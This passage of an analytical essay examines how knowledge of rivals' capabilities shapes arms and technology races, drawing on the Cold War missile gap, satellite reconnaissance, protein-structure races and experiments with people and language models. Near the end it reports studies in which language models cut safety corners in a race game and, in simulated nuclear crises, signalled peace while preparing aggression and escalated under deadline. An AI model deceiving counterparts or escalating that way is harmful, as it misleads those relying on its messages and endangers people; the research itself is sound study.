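| February 1960, CIA and Air Force | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-year |
| February 1960, Army and Navy | 50 by mid-year |
| June 1961, joint estimate | 50 to 100 |
| June 1961, Air Force | At least 120 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | "A few" |
| September 1961, joint estimate | 10 to 25 launchers |
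| Later accounts | 4 |

There were signs of the truth as early as August 1958, when the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that made the American Atlas missile, pointed out that a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready for use. Either the CIA had missed many tests or its forecast of 100 Soviet missiles by 1959 or 1960 was wrong. Lanphier, whose company stood to gain from a large Soviet programme, thought the CIA had missed tests. Over the following months, the CIA reluctantly concluded that its forecast was wrong.

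But it had no good evidence for a new one. Showing that the Soviets had hardly any missiles meant searching most of a vast country, while finding a single base would have proved that they had deployed some. U-2s had covered only part of the country when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. That August, one successful mission by a Corona reconnaissance satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

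The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reproduces the September estimate that ended the argument over the missile gap. The agencies still thought they had good coverage of only a little more than half of the most likely deployment areas, and the Air Force still believed there were about 50 launchers. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the United States learned in 1961 that the Soviets had four missiles to its own 40. Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear war planner at the time, told The Real News that he had seen the figure of four. The official estimate was several times higher.

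### Why the build-up continued

Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, told the broadcaster WGBH that he and his superior, Robert McNamara, had concluded by February or March 1961 that the missile gap was in America's favour. The United States went on to build 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles, so ignorance about the Soviet force cannot explain most of the build-up.

Domestic politics partly explains the American missile buildup. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986), Gilpatric recalled that the Air Force first wanted several thousand Minutemen, then 2,000, and took the decision to build 1,000 very hard. According to Ellsberg, McNamara could not justify more than about 400 but feared impeachment if he asked for fewer than 1,000. Ellsberg also cited Raymond Garthoff, an official who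 had worked on a review of what the new estimates meant. The group asked whether American forces were adequate, but not whether they might be too large.

The new information may still have kept the build-up smaller than it would otherwise have been. As Ellsberg said, it was not easy to argue for thousands of missiles when the Soviets had four. But McNamara also had to plan for the Soviet force of later years. The September estimate predicted 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and in October 1963 the agencies counted 105 to 120, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*. A correct report that a rival is behind gives a government little reason to stop building if it expects the rival to catch up.

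The count of four Soviet ICBMs was some evidence against the worst fears, because a government bent on a surprise attack would probably have built more. But it was not enough to demolish the belief that the Soviets were preparing to conquer the world, as Ellsberg thought it should have been. The Soviets also had an estimated 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, mostly within reach of Europe. And the agencies had a plausible technical explanation for the shortage of ICBMs: the first model was so cumbersome that Soviet leaders had apparently decided to wait for a better one.

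### Gilpatric's speech and the missiles in Cuba

On 25 September 1961, four days after the new estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop published its main finding in *The Washington Post*. The administration confirmed the American lead on 21 October, when Gilpatric spoke to businessmen in Virginia. According to excerpts in Time's *Our Real Strength*, he said that even after a surprise attack the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets could use in a first strike. He later said the speech was meant to show the Soviet Union, which was threatening Western access to Berlin, that the United States was ready to resist, and to encourage European allies to spend more on conventional forces.

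Khrushchev already knew the state of his own missile force. He now learned that the Americans knew it too, as did everyone else he had been trying to impress. Naftali argues that Khrushchev had boasted because he was weak and feared that the United States would exploit that weakness. Once his bluff had been exposed, he needed real missiles, and in the spring of 1962 he decided to send some to Cuba. He already had many medium-range missiles, which could reach much of the United States from there.

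The timing and the technical troubles that delayed the newer Soviet ICBMs both fit the argument that the speech helped cause the crisis. But Khrushchev's fears for Cuba and designs on West Berlin, which Jervis describes, gave him reasons that did not depend on the speech. American-backed exiles had invaded Cuba in April 1961, and the Soviet Union would have been behind in missiles even without the speech. The speech probably made the problem more urgent, but nobody has shown that Khrushchev would have kept the missiles out of Cuba without it.

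The Soviets knew they were far behind but kept building missiles, unlike the laggards in some models, who give up. By October 1972 they had an estimated 1,527 ICBM launchers, according to a CIA document released on The Black Vault. The United States had 1,054.

### Counting silos from orbit

American satellites tracked this build-up closely, but the analysts who counted the silos had trouble explaining why the Soviets were building them. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* describes a long disagreement in the 1960s over whether the Soviets were seeking superiority in every area or knew they could not achieve it.

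In May 1972 the two governments agreed on limits without settling that question. They signed a treaty restricting missile defences and a five-year agreement freezing the number of ICBM launchers. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. The agreement limited launchers instead of missiles because a silo takes many months to build and is hard to conceal from above, while a spare missile can be stored indoors. Neither side had to let in inspectors who might expose its weak points.

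Satellites could not see how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement did not limit the number of warheads. Both sides kept fitting several to each missile, so part of the race shifted to an area that was harder to observe. Nor did satellites alone produce the agreement. They had been flying for more than a decade by then, and the Soviets had little reason to accept a freeze until they had caught up. In the models of technology races, rivals who know they are level cut corners to get ahead. In this case, both sides could see that they were roughly equal, which made it easier to agree on a limit, probably because neither expected to gain an advantage from a few more silos.

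### Sensors that find targets

The satellite images used to count silos for a treaty also show an attacker where the silos are. Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that this is becoming a serious problem. Nuclear forces survive an attack because they are hardened, hidden or numerous. More accurate warheads make hardening less useful, and better sensors make it harder to hide mobile missiles and submarines. Lieber and Press therefore warned that deep cuts in arsenals could be risky, since a small force is easier to destroy.

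Accurate information about where weapons are can speed up a race even if nobody intends to attack. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a country hides 20 launchers, and that an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker has only a 12 percent chance of destroying them all. If better sensors raise the 90 percent to 99, the chance of destroying them all rises to 82 percent. The country could lower it to 37 percent by building another 80 launchers.

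Geist (2023), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, argued that artificial intelligence may help an attacker interpret images but may also help the defender deceive sensors with decoys and false signals. Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, doubted that even very capable AI would soon let one great power disarm another. The attacker would have to succeed against submarines, mobile launchers and silos at almost the same time, with no chance to rehearse, while the defender kept adapting.

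These replies are persuasive about large arsenals but less so about small ones. In the example, a 12 percent chance of complete success is far too low to tempt a sane attacker, but a state with 20 launchers may not know whether its rival's chance is 12 percent or 82 percent. That state has reason to build more even if Lieber and Press are wrong about the technology. In 2021, researchers using commercial satellite images found that China was building about 300 new missile silos. One plausible explanation is that China feared its older, smaller force would not survive an attack, although it may also have wanted more influence in a crisis.

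Verifying a treaty and targeting missiles do not always require the same information. An attacker needs to know where each mobile missile currently is. A treaty partner needs to know how many exist, and inspectors can count them as they leave the factory without learning where they go next.

### How well the history fits the model

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model of technology races with four cases, sorted by whether information about capabilities was private or public and by how far the laggard trailed a capable leader.

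| Case | Information | Gap | Risk the laggard took, in their view |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM race | Private | Large | High |
| Space race | Public | Small | High |
| South African bomb | Private | Small | Low |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Public | Large | Low |

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States rushed in the ICBM race because it thought it was behind and Khrushchev had not backed up his claims with proof. This captures the fear of 1957 to 1960 quite well. But the United States, which they treat as the laggard, was ahead for part of that time, and it built most of its missiles after finding this out. The Americans also had a false estimate, whereas each state in the model is unsure of its rival's capability but knows the correct odds. Finally, the risk in the model is an accident caused by cutting safety. Building 1,000 missiles does not in itself mean cutting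 safety, and Emery-Xu and colleagues do not show that the Americans built them carelessly.

The space race is a better example of haste. After Sputnik, the United States hurried its Vanguard rocket, which failed in December 1957, and launched its first satellite on an Army rocket in January 1958. The failed launch did not endanger the world, however. The space race and the missile race are also awkward to count as separate cases, one public and one private, because the rocket that launched Sputnik was the first Soviet ICBM. American Heritage describes how Sputnik's launch fed American fears of a missile gap. The launch proved that the Soviets had a powerful rocket but left Americans guessing how many they had, so it gave accurate information about the space race while encouraging a mistake about the missile race.

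South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 and then dismantled them. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that secrecy prevented a race. But South Africa was decades behind the superpowers, and its neighbours had no nuclear programmes to speed up. The secrecy was also incomplete. In 1977 the Soviets found a test site in the Kalahari Desert by satellite and told the Americans. The discovery led to international pressure, and South Africa abandoned the test.

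Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, nearly all the states without nuclear weapons have promised not to acquire them. Emery-Xu and colleagues think these states hold back because everyone can see that they are too far behind. Some surely do, but many also have allies with nuclear weapons, value the civilian technology they get in return, or fear punishment. Their own examples of restraint, Argentina and Brazil, were mainly rivals of each other and had programmes at a similar stage. According to the model, openness between closely matched rivals should have been dangerous. Instead, the two countries agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear facilities, and both joined the treaty later in the decade.

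## Statistical studies of information, conflict and innovation

Histories of single races cannot show how often accurate information calms rivals, so political scientists and economists have compared many disputes and research projects. Because they can seldom observe what the rivals knew, they use recorded facts that should have affected it, such as whether a state had a spy satellite or when a company's patent application became public.

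### Satellites and surprise attacks

Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke studied conflicts between states from 1950 to 2010. They reported in Good Authority that governments that operated reconnaissance satellites were significantly less likely to suffer a large-scale attack, after allowing for alliances, power and proximity. A more limited test suggested that commercial satellite images, which became widely available around 2000, also made attacks less likely.

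Early and Gartzke's explanation, in an article for the Lowy Institute, is that satellites work even when everyone knows about them. A spy is useless once recognised, but a government that knows a satellite is overhead still cannot easily hide an army from it, so it expects to lose the advantage of surprise. The state that owns the satellite also has less reason to strike first out of fear. Satellites can help an attacker too, but Early and Gartzke think that an advantage both sides know about usually leads to concessions instead of war.

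The main weakness of the study is that states with satellites differ from other states. For decades only a few governments could afford satellites, and those governments were hard to attack for other reasons. Early and Gartzke took power into account, but differences such as the quality of a government's other intelligence are harder to adjust for. A lack of attacks also doesn't mean that rivals have stopped racing, since the superpowers kept building missiles while they watched each other from orbit.

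Shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Early and Gartzke wrote that Russia could no longer hide such an operation and that the size of the force it would need without surprise might make Vladimir Putin hesitate. Russia could not hide the build-up, but it invaded anyway. They had also warned that satellites show what an army is doing but not why. After the invasion, they noted in 360info that people watching the evening news could learn more about Russian troop positions than many heads of state could in earlier wars. One invasion does not refute a statistical pattern, but it shows that an attacker that still expects to win may invade even when others can see its preparations.

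### Secret allies and equal rivals

In 2016 Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub studied mutual optimism more directly by looking at secret alliances, a kind of private information that would make a state confident. Suppose two states each appear to have an even chance of winning a war, but each has a secret ally that raises its own estimate to 65 percent. Their estimates add to 130 percent, so they may be unable to agree on a settlement. If both alliances became public, the estimates would fall back to about 50 percent each. Bas and Schub found that conflict was more likely when secret alliances gave both sides grounds for optimism.

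This is some of the best evidence that hidden capabilities cause conflict, but a state may also seek a secret ally because it already expects a war. Researchers can count only the secret treaties that later came to light, so some states they treat as having none may have had one.

Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, used the balance of power as an indirect measure of uncertainty. Reed argued that a state is most uncertain about the terms a rival would accept when they are about equally strong, and found that militarised conflict was more likely between such states.

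A made-up example shows one reason equality might matter. Suppose a state's chance of winning is its share of the two sides' combined strength. State A has 100 units. A thinks B has 80, but B thinks it has 120. A then puts its own chance of winning at 56 percent and B puts A's chance at 45 percent, a difference of about 10 points. If B were ten times as strong and they disagreed by the same proportion, the estimates would be 11 and 8 percent, a difference of about 3 points. If the two sides' combined losses from war equaled 5 percent of the prize, only the evenly matched pair would have no settlement that both preferred to fighting.

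However, Reed inferred uncertainty from the balance of power, and equally strong states may fight for other reasons. Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, traces the link between relative strength and conflict to how, when and where states enter the international system. States tend to enter in geographical clusters, and their capabilities change little afterwards. States of similar strength may therefore often be neighbours of about the same age, and such neighbours could fight over a new border even if each knew exactly how strong the other was.

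Evenly matched rivals are also the most dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model of technology races, but there the danger arises because they know they are level. If Reed is right, equal rivals have the most to gain from better information about each other's strength, whereas in the technology race that information leads them to cut corners on safety. A correlation between equality and conflict cannot show which effect is larger, because the data do not record what the rivals knew and cover wars rather than the accidents the model describes.

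### Spending estimates and arms races

Governments respond to what they believe about a rival's spending, which may differ from what the rival spends. In the early 1980s, a growing number of studies questioned whether American defence spending responded to Soviet spending, although officials routinely cited Soviet spending to justify increases. In *U.S. Defense Spending and the Soviet Estimate*, Ostrom and Marra (1986) modelled the American budget in several steps, using a new estimate of Soviet spending and data on public opinion. They concluded that the United States reacted to estimated Soviet spending, and that this reaction accounted for a large part of the American increases after 1978.

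American analysts overestimated Soviet defence spending in the 1980s, so part of the American build-up was probably a response to Soviet spending that did not exist. A more accurate estimate might have slowed the build-up. But growing fear of the Soviet Union could have raised both the estimates and the American budget. If so, officials might have found another reason to spend more, as British ministers did in July 1909.

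Slowing a build-up would matter more if arms races made war more likely. In 1979 Michael Wallace reported that 23 of 28 disputes between racing states had led to war, compared with 3 of 71 other disputes. Critics objected that most of his evidence came from the two world wars, which he had split into many separate cases. When Paul Diehl re-examined the question in 1983, he found that 3 of 13 disputes between racing states had led to war, compared with 9 of 73 others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

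In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) tried to settle the argument by combining different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. The link between arms races and war was positive and significant in every combination, and removing disputed cases from the world wars made little difference. In one comparison, 26 percent of disputes with an arms race led to war (14 of 53), compared with 8 percent of those without one (17 of 204). She also found that many of the races Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful were between countries that went to war within five years.

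Sample's result is more believable than Wallace's, but it does not prove that arms races cause wars. Suppose that disputes over territory lead to war 40 percent of the time and other disputes 5 percent, whether or not the states are racing. If 60 percent of the disputes with an arms race and 9 percent of those without one were about territory, the war rates would again be 26 and 8 percent. Studies that start from disputes also miss any arms race that deterred a dispute. None of these studies separates states that raced because they misjudged each other from states that understood each other well.

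### Rushed proteins

The closest measured case of cutting corners in a technology race comes from structural biology, where scientists compete to be the first to publish the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores the quality of the work behind each structure. One of these scores measures how fine a detail the experiment could detect, and researchers cannot manipulate it.

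Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each structure would attract, using facts that scientists would have known before they started. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The more promising structures were 60 percent more likely to be involved in a race. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, but the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, roughly the gap between an average structure and one at the 25th percentile.

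Hill and Stein tested whether important proteins were just harder to study, but adjusting for complexity made little difference to the results. They also looked at structures from government-funded groups whose job was to cover a wide range of proteins. These groups had less reason to hurry because they published only about 20 percent of their structures in journals, whereas other scientists published more than 80 percent. Quality fell more sharply with importance among the scientists competing to publish, which difficulty alone would not explain.

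They also ran a survey experiment with scientists from several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project seemed. Scientists who thought a project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks. Randomization separates the effect of beliefs about competition from the effect of the work's difficulty, although people may behave differently in a survey than in a laboratory.

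Such beliefs are often wrong. According to iSchools, Hill and Stein surveyed 877 structural biologists, who significantly overestimated both their chance of being "scooped", or beaten to publication, and how much it would hurt them. On average, they put the chance at 27 percent. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that scooped teams were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, though about 20 percent less likely to get into a top journal. Scientists who knew this would probably take more care, just as teams in the models do when they learn that coming second is less bad than they thought.

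### Rivals' failures and published patents

Drug companies learn a lot about each other's projects because clinical trials leave a public record. When a rival's drug fails, a company may expand its plans because it expects to sell more with one competitor gone, or scale them back because it worries that its own drug will fail for the same reason.

*Trials and Terminations* (Krieger 2021) compared these effects using drug projects from 1997 to 2014 in phase II trials, usually the first major test of whether a drug works and is safe. It compared how often companies ended projects after a relevant rival failed with how often they ended projects at a similar stage without such news.

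| Rival project that failed | Rate at which companies ended their own projects |
|---|---|
| Same disease market and same technology | More than doubled |
| Different market, same technology | Rose by 18 percent |
| Same market, different technology | No change on average |

For example, an 18 percent rise would increase a company's chance of ending a project in a given quarter from 5 percent to about 6 percent. Companies responded more to bad news about their technology than to the prospect of less competition. The failure of a different technology in the same market made them more likely to continue only when there were few competitors.

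Two similar drugs may also fail without either company learning from the other, but several checks by Krieger suggested that this did not explain the results. If companies had not learned from rivals, they might have spent 1,683 more project-quarters on phase II trials, an increase of 3.7 percent.

But expecting to learn from rivals may also encourage risk. Krieger found signs that when more of a company's competitors used the same technology, the company was more willing to test drugs that were likely to fail. It can start a risky project, watch its competitors' projects, and stop early if those fail. If the experiments were dangerous to outsiders, learning from rivals could increase the number of dangerous projects even though it helped companies abandon bad ones sooner.

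In a 2023 paper, Deepak Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu studied a 1999 law that made American patent applications public sooner. Applications had previously stayed secret until the patent was granted. The law required the patent office to publish most new applications 18 months after filing, about two years earlier than before on average. The three researchers compared American patents with European patents that covered the same inventions but were not affected by the law.

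After the change, later patents cited the American ones more often and sooner. Very similar patents overlapped less, and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that inventors were duplicating less of each other's work. Companies in fields where patents took longer to be granted raised their research spending, and a delay one standard deviation longer was associated with an increase of about 4 percent. Earlier publication seems to have made research less wasteful without reducing the amount of it. However, citations are an imperfect measure of learning, and a patent application describes an invention that already exists, so it does not show how close a rival is to the next one.

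### The missing comparison

None of these studies measures how knowing a rival's capability changes the care a side takes in a race. Early and Gartzke counted attacks, and the studies of drugs and patents measured investment and duplication. Hill and Stein measured quality, but the scientists they studied mostly hide their progress from one another. Their results show that people hurry when they expect close competition, but the models predict this whether capabilities are private or public.

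The models predict that openness makes evenly matched rivals hurry and lets a clear leader slow down. Testing this would require comparing laboratories that can see each other's progress with similar laboratories that cannot. The effect on the whole field would depend on how many laboratories are in a close race. If 100 laboratories each believed they had a 27 percent chance of being scooped, but only 5 had a rival close enough to beat them, openness would give those 5 a reason to hurry and the other 95 a reason to take their time.

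Average quality would then probably improve, because scientists can repeat a poor protein experiment for about $120,000, and Hill and Stein found that later work recovered most of the lost quality. But if one careless winner could cause an irreversible disaster, the 5 close races might matter more than the 95 teams that slowed down.

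## Experiments with people and with language models

An experimenter can decide what rivals know about each other, which nobody can do with real governments or companies. In the experiment closest to a race for AI, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to run an imaginary company in a technology race (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*).

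### Safe and Unsafe steps

In each round, both players choose between Safe, which moves them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moves them one and a half. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and players who are level split the prize. Players also earn points in every round: 1 each if both choose Safe, 2 each if both choose Unsafe, and, if they differ, 2.4 for the Unsafe player and 0.6 for the Safe one.

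The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback is the share of the winner's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10, 60 or 90 percent. The loser cannot suffer a setback, so a player's own corner-cutting can hurt it only if it wins, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Unlike in that model, the winner's setback does not hurt its rival.

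Taking a small risk against a careful opponent substantially raises a player's average score, even when the maximum chance of a setback is 90 percent. If a race lasts nine rounds and both players always choose Safe, they tie and get 59 points each. If one of them instead chooses Unsafe once, that player wins outright, with a 10 percent chance of a setback, and gets about 99 points on average.

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. After the first round, they chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and about 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Participants were not more careful at 90 percent than at 60, as Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted they would be. Their taste for risk, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices.

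The rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's choice. In one analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. In another analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, the effect in the paper's title, is weaker. Players who were behind seemed more willing to choose Unsafe, but the pattern was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). It also applied mainly when both players had just chosen Safe. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and their rival Safe, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their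 original predictions had failed, so the experiment suggests the effect but does not establish it.

Every player could see the rival's position, last choice, earnings and accumulated risk throughout, so the experiment shows how people behave when they know how far ahead or behind they are, but not how they would behave without that knowledge. If players do tend to copy each other, accurate information about a rival's conduct should calm a race when the rival has been careful and speed it up when the rival has not.

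### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the same game, each playing against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The figure was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 percent for the three Gemini models.

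Some of the models responded much more strongly than people to the stated danger. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Share of Unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
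| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 responded even more strongly to the level of risk, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Accurate information about the technology would greatly affect these models' choices but would hardly affect GPT-5-nano's.

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its rival's last move was a weak predictor of its next choice. When Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's choices, the rival's last move carried 48 percent of the predictive weight for people, 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. People also varied more. The researchers sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play and found all eleven among people, whereas 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three mostly safe patterns.

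The models reacted differently to being behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano chose it about 85 percent of the time regardless of its position. When the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, GPT-5-nano's pattern reversed, to 63 percent in the lead and 50 percent in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal is only partly a reaction to position, because a player that keeps choosing Unsafe is likely to end up in the lead.

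The description of the executive affected choices more than the gap did. Changing it from very cautious to very fond of risk raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. How a model responds to bad news about its position may therefore depend largely on the instructions it is given.

It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested understanding only in Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. Larger models may do much better, but we cannot confirm that from sensible-looking moves alone.

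### Hiding the weapons

Economists have varied what rivals can see in an arms race. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, had pairs of Australian students earn money over 12 rounds. In each round, a player could buy one weapon for $1 and could also pay $1.50 to strike. If the striker had more weapons, the victim lost their past earnings and 90 percent of their future ones. If the players had equal numbers of weapons, both suffered these losses, and if the striker had fewer, only the striker did. After the last purchases, the players had one more chance to strike.

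Most players bought several weapons. Nobody could gain money by striking, so players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would never have bought any.

| Version of the game | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spending on weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Level start, weapons visible | 13 of 29 | $7.22 |
| Level start, weapons hidden | 3 of 29 | $7.60 |
| One player starts half a weapon ahead, weapons visible | 21 of 30 | $2.43 |
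| The same head start, with trade | 7 of 26 | $3.27 |

Hiding the weapons made strikes much rarer. When players could see each other's weapons, one side pulled ahead in 17 pairs, and 13 of these ended in a strike, nine of them immediately. When the weapons were hidden, one side pulled ahead in 16 pairs without either player knowing it, and none of these pairs ended in a strike. The three strikes in the hidden version were all between equally armed players and ruined both sides. One of the players who struck said afterwards that it had been a mistake.

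Accurate information was dangerous here because the stronger player could see that striking was safe. When weapons were hidden, any strike might have been suicidal. Transparency did not reduce spending either. Among pairs that stayed at peace, players spent more when weapons were visible ($10.38) than when they were hidden ($7.96). That comparison is less reliable, because the pairs that stayed at peace with visible weapons were mostly those in which both players had bought a weapon every round.

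The size of the gap mattered too. Of the nine pairs with a head start and no trade that stayed at peace, seven kept a gap of at least one and a half weapons. A player could buy only one weapon per round, so a leader that far ahead could wait a round without being overtaken. Fifteen of the 21 strikes came when the players were only half a weapon apart, although nine of those were in the first round, when no other gap was possible.

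These results seem to conflict with Early and Gartzke's finding that states with reconnaissance satellites suffered fewer large attacks. But satellites mainly help a defender see an attack coming, whereas defenders in Abbink and colleagues' experiment had no way to act on a warning. Real rivals can also make concessions once they know who is stronger. In the version with trade, players bargained over $7 each round until one of them struck. If they agreed on a division, their shares replaced their usual earnings, which were at most $3.40 each. With these gains to lose, players who knew the gap between them struck in 27 percent of pairs, down from 70 percent without trade.

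### Bargains that one side can break

Quek (2013), in *Rationalist Causes of War*, tested Fearon's two main explanations for war, private information and commitment problems, on 70 students at Harvard. Player A demanded a share of a 10-point prize, and player B could accept or fight. Each side lost 2 points if they fought. At first they were equally strong, so a war would bring each side 5 points before that loss. Later A grew stronger, and a war would bring A 7 points and B 3.

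In some games A's first demand was binding, while in others A could raise it after growing stronger. Some players knew each other's cost of war. Others knew only their own and believed their rival's was equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4.

| Share of games that ended in war | Both costs known | Rival's cost unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A's first demand is binding | 17% | 23% |
| A can raise its demand later | 63% | 55% |

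When A could raise its demand, B had good reason to fight early, because an immediate war would give it 3 points and waiting could leave it with only 1. Quek swapped the rules halfway through the experiment. Wars rose from 22 to 67 percent of games among players who lost the binding rule, and fell from 63 to 25 percent among those who gained it. All the players knew that power was about to shift, so the result supports Powell's argument that rivals can fight without misjudging each other.

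*Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek, 2015) reported that information about costs had no significant effect when power was shifting. But the design left little chance that ignorance would cause a war, because every player's actual cost was 2. When demands are binding, a player A who thinks that B's cost could be anything from 0 to 4 does best by demanding 6 or 7 points, and a B whose cost is 2 has no reason to refuse either demand. Perfectly rational players would therefore have fought no more wars with hidden costs than with known ones. Quek also hid only the players' costs of fighting, not their strength. The experiment is good evidence that commitment problems cause conflict, but only weak evidence that private information does not.

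In a later experiment on shifting power, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that high costs of fighting almost eliminated preventive wars if the rising side made a large enough offer at the start. Telling a state that it is declining may therefore be less dangerous under those conditions.

### Showing good intentions

Yoder and Haynes used Kydd's model, in which two players meet twice, to test whether people can recognise a peaceful rival from its restraint. Their 321 subjects, almost all undergraduates, knew whether they were peaceful themselves and were told the chance that the other player was peaceful (one in three, one in two or two in three). The stakes of the first meeting ranged from a fifth to twice those of the second.

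Cooperation was a better sign that a player was peaceful when the stakes were higher. Peaceful players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest. A cooperative move also raised people's trust more when the stakes had been higher. As Kydd's model predicts, pairs of peaceful players cooperated most often in the second meeting when the stakes of the first had been moderate.

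But they cooperated much less than the model predicts. When a rival had a one-in-three chance of being peaceful, 60 to 80 percent of peaceful pairs failed to cooperate in the second meeting, even when the stakes in the first had been moderate. Some peaceful players did not dare to cooperate first, and others were still unsure about their rival after a friendly move. The players had only each other's behaviour as evidence, and proof from a source they both trusted might have worked better.

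### Nuclear crises played by language models

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary nuclear states. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) evaluates how models tend to act in scenarios about escalation, proliferation and arms control. A model may judge its rival correctly and attack anyway, so a tendency to escalate does not show that it misread the rival.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) examines in more detail how models judge rivals. In its simulated crises between nuclear powers, a language model led each side: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. The models reasoned about what their opponent believed and intended, and about their own ability to deceive and to detect deception. They also signalled peace while preparing aggressive moves, so an opponent that believed their messages would have been misled.

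A rival could also have recorded a model's past behaviour accurately and still been wrong about its next move. One model seemed passive when the crisis had no fixed end, but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a deadline. As with Stalin in 1950, what a player will do depends on its circumstances as well as its aims.

Detailed reasoning about a rival's intentions may still reach the wrong conclusion. In simulations, researchers can check this by comparing what one side believed with what the other was planning, which historians can seldom do. However, the results may not carry over to human leaders. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues reported that human experts and language models behaved differently in wargames.

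### An experiment on the gap itself

Experiments with small stakes can still test a model's logic, which usually depends on the relative size of payoffs rather than their absolute size. They are less useful for predicting how often real leaders would attack, because a student may ruin a stranger's earnings much more readily than a president would start a war. The difference in conflict between two versions of a game is therefore more credible than the rate of conflict in either, although experienced leaders might also respond differently to the information.

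Scripted games also leave out most of what rivals can do. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes freer games in which people acted out an AI race. Theft of AI models or the secrets behind them was one of the most common events across the games. A real developer has to protect a secret capability from thieves, while an experimenter can simply declare it secret.

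The missing experiment would combine the race of Fernández Domingos and Han with the hidden weapons of Abbink and colleagues. Some pairs would start level, and in others one player would start six steps ahead. That is a large lead, because over nine rounds a player who always chooses Unsafe gains only four and a half steps on one who always chooses Safe. Half of the pairs in each group would see the gap. The rest would know only their own position and that some pairs start level while others don't.

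To hide the gap, the rules would have to change so that each player's earnings per round depend only on its own choice. In the existing game, players can infer a rival's choice from their own earnings, because a Safe player who gets 0.6 points instead of 1 knows that the rival chose Unsafe. They can then use that choice to update their estimate of the gap. A further version could show the choices but hide the head start, to separate the effect of information about conduct from that of information about capability.

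A setback would also have to wipe out both players' earnings, since the disaster in the models harms everyone. The loser of a safe race could receive part of the prize, with a smaller share representing greater enmity. The level of enmity matters because public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low enough, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes.

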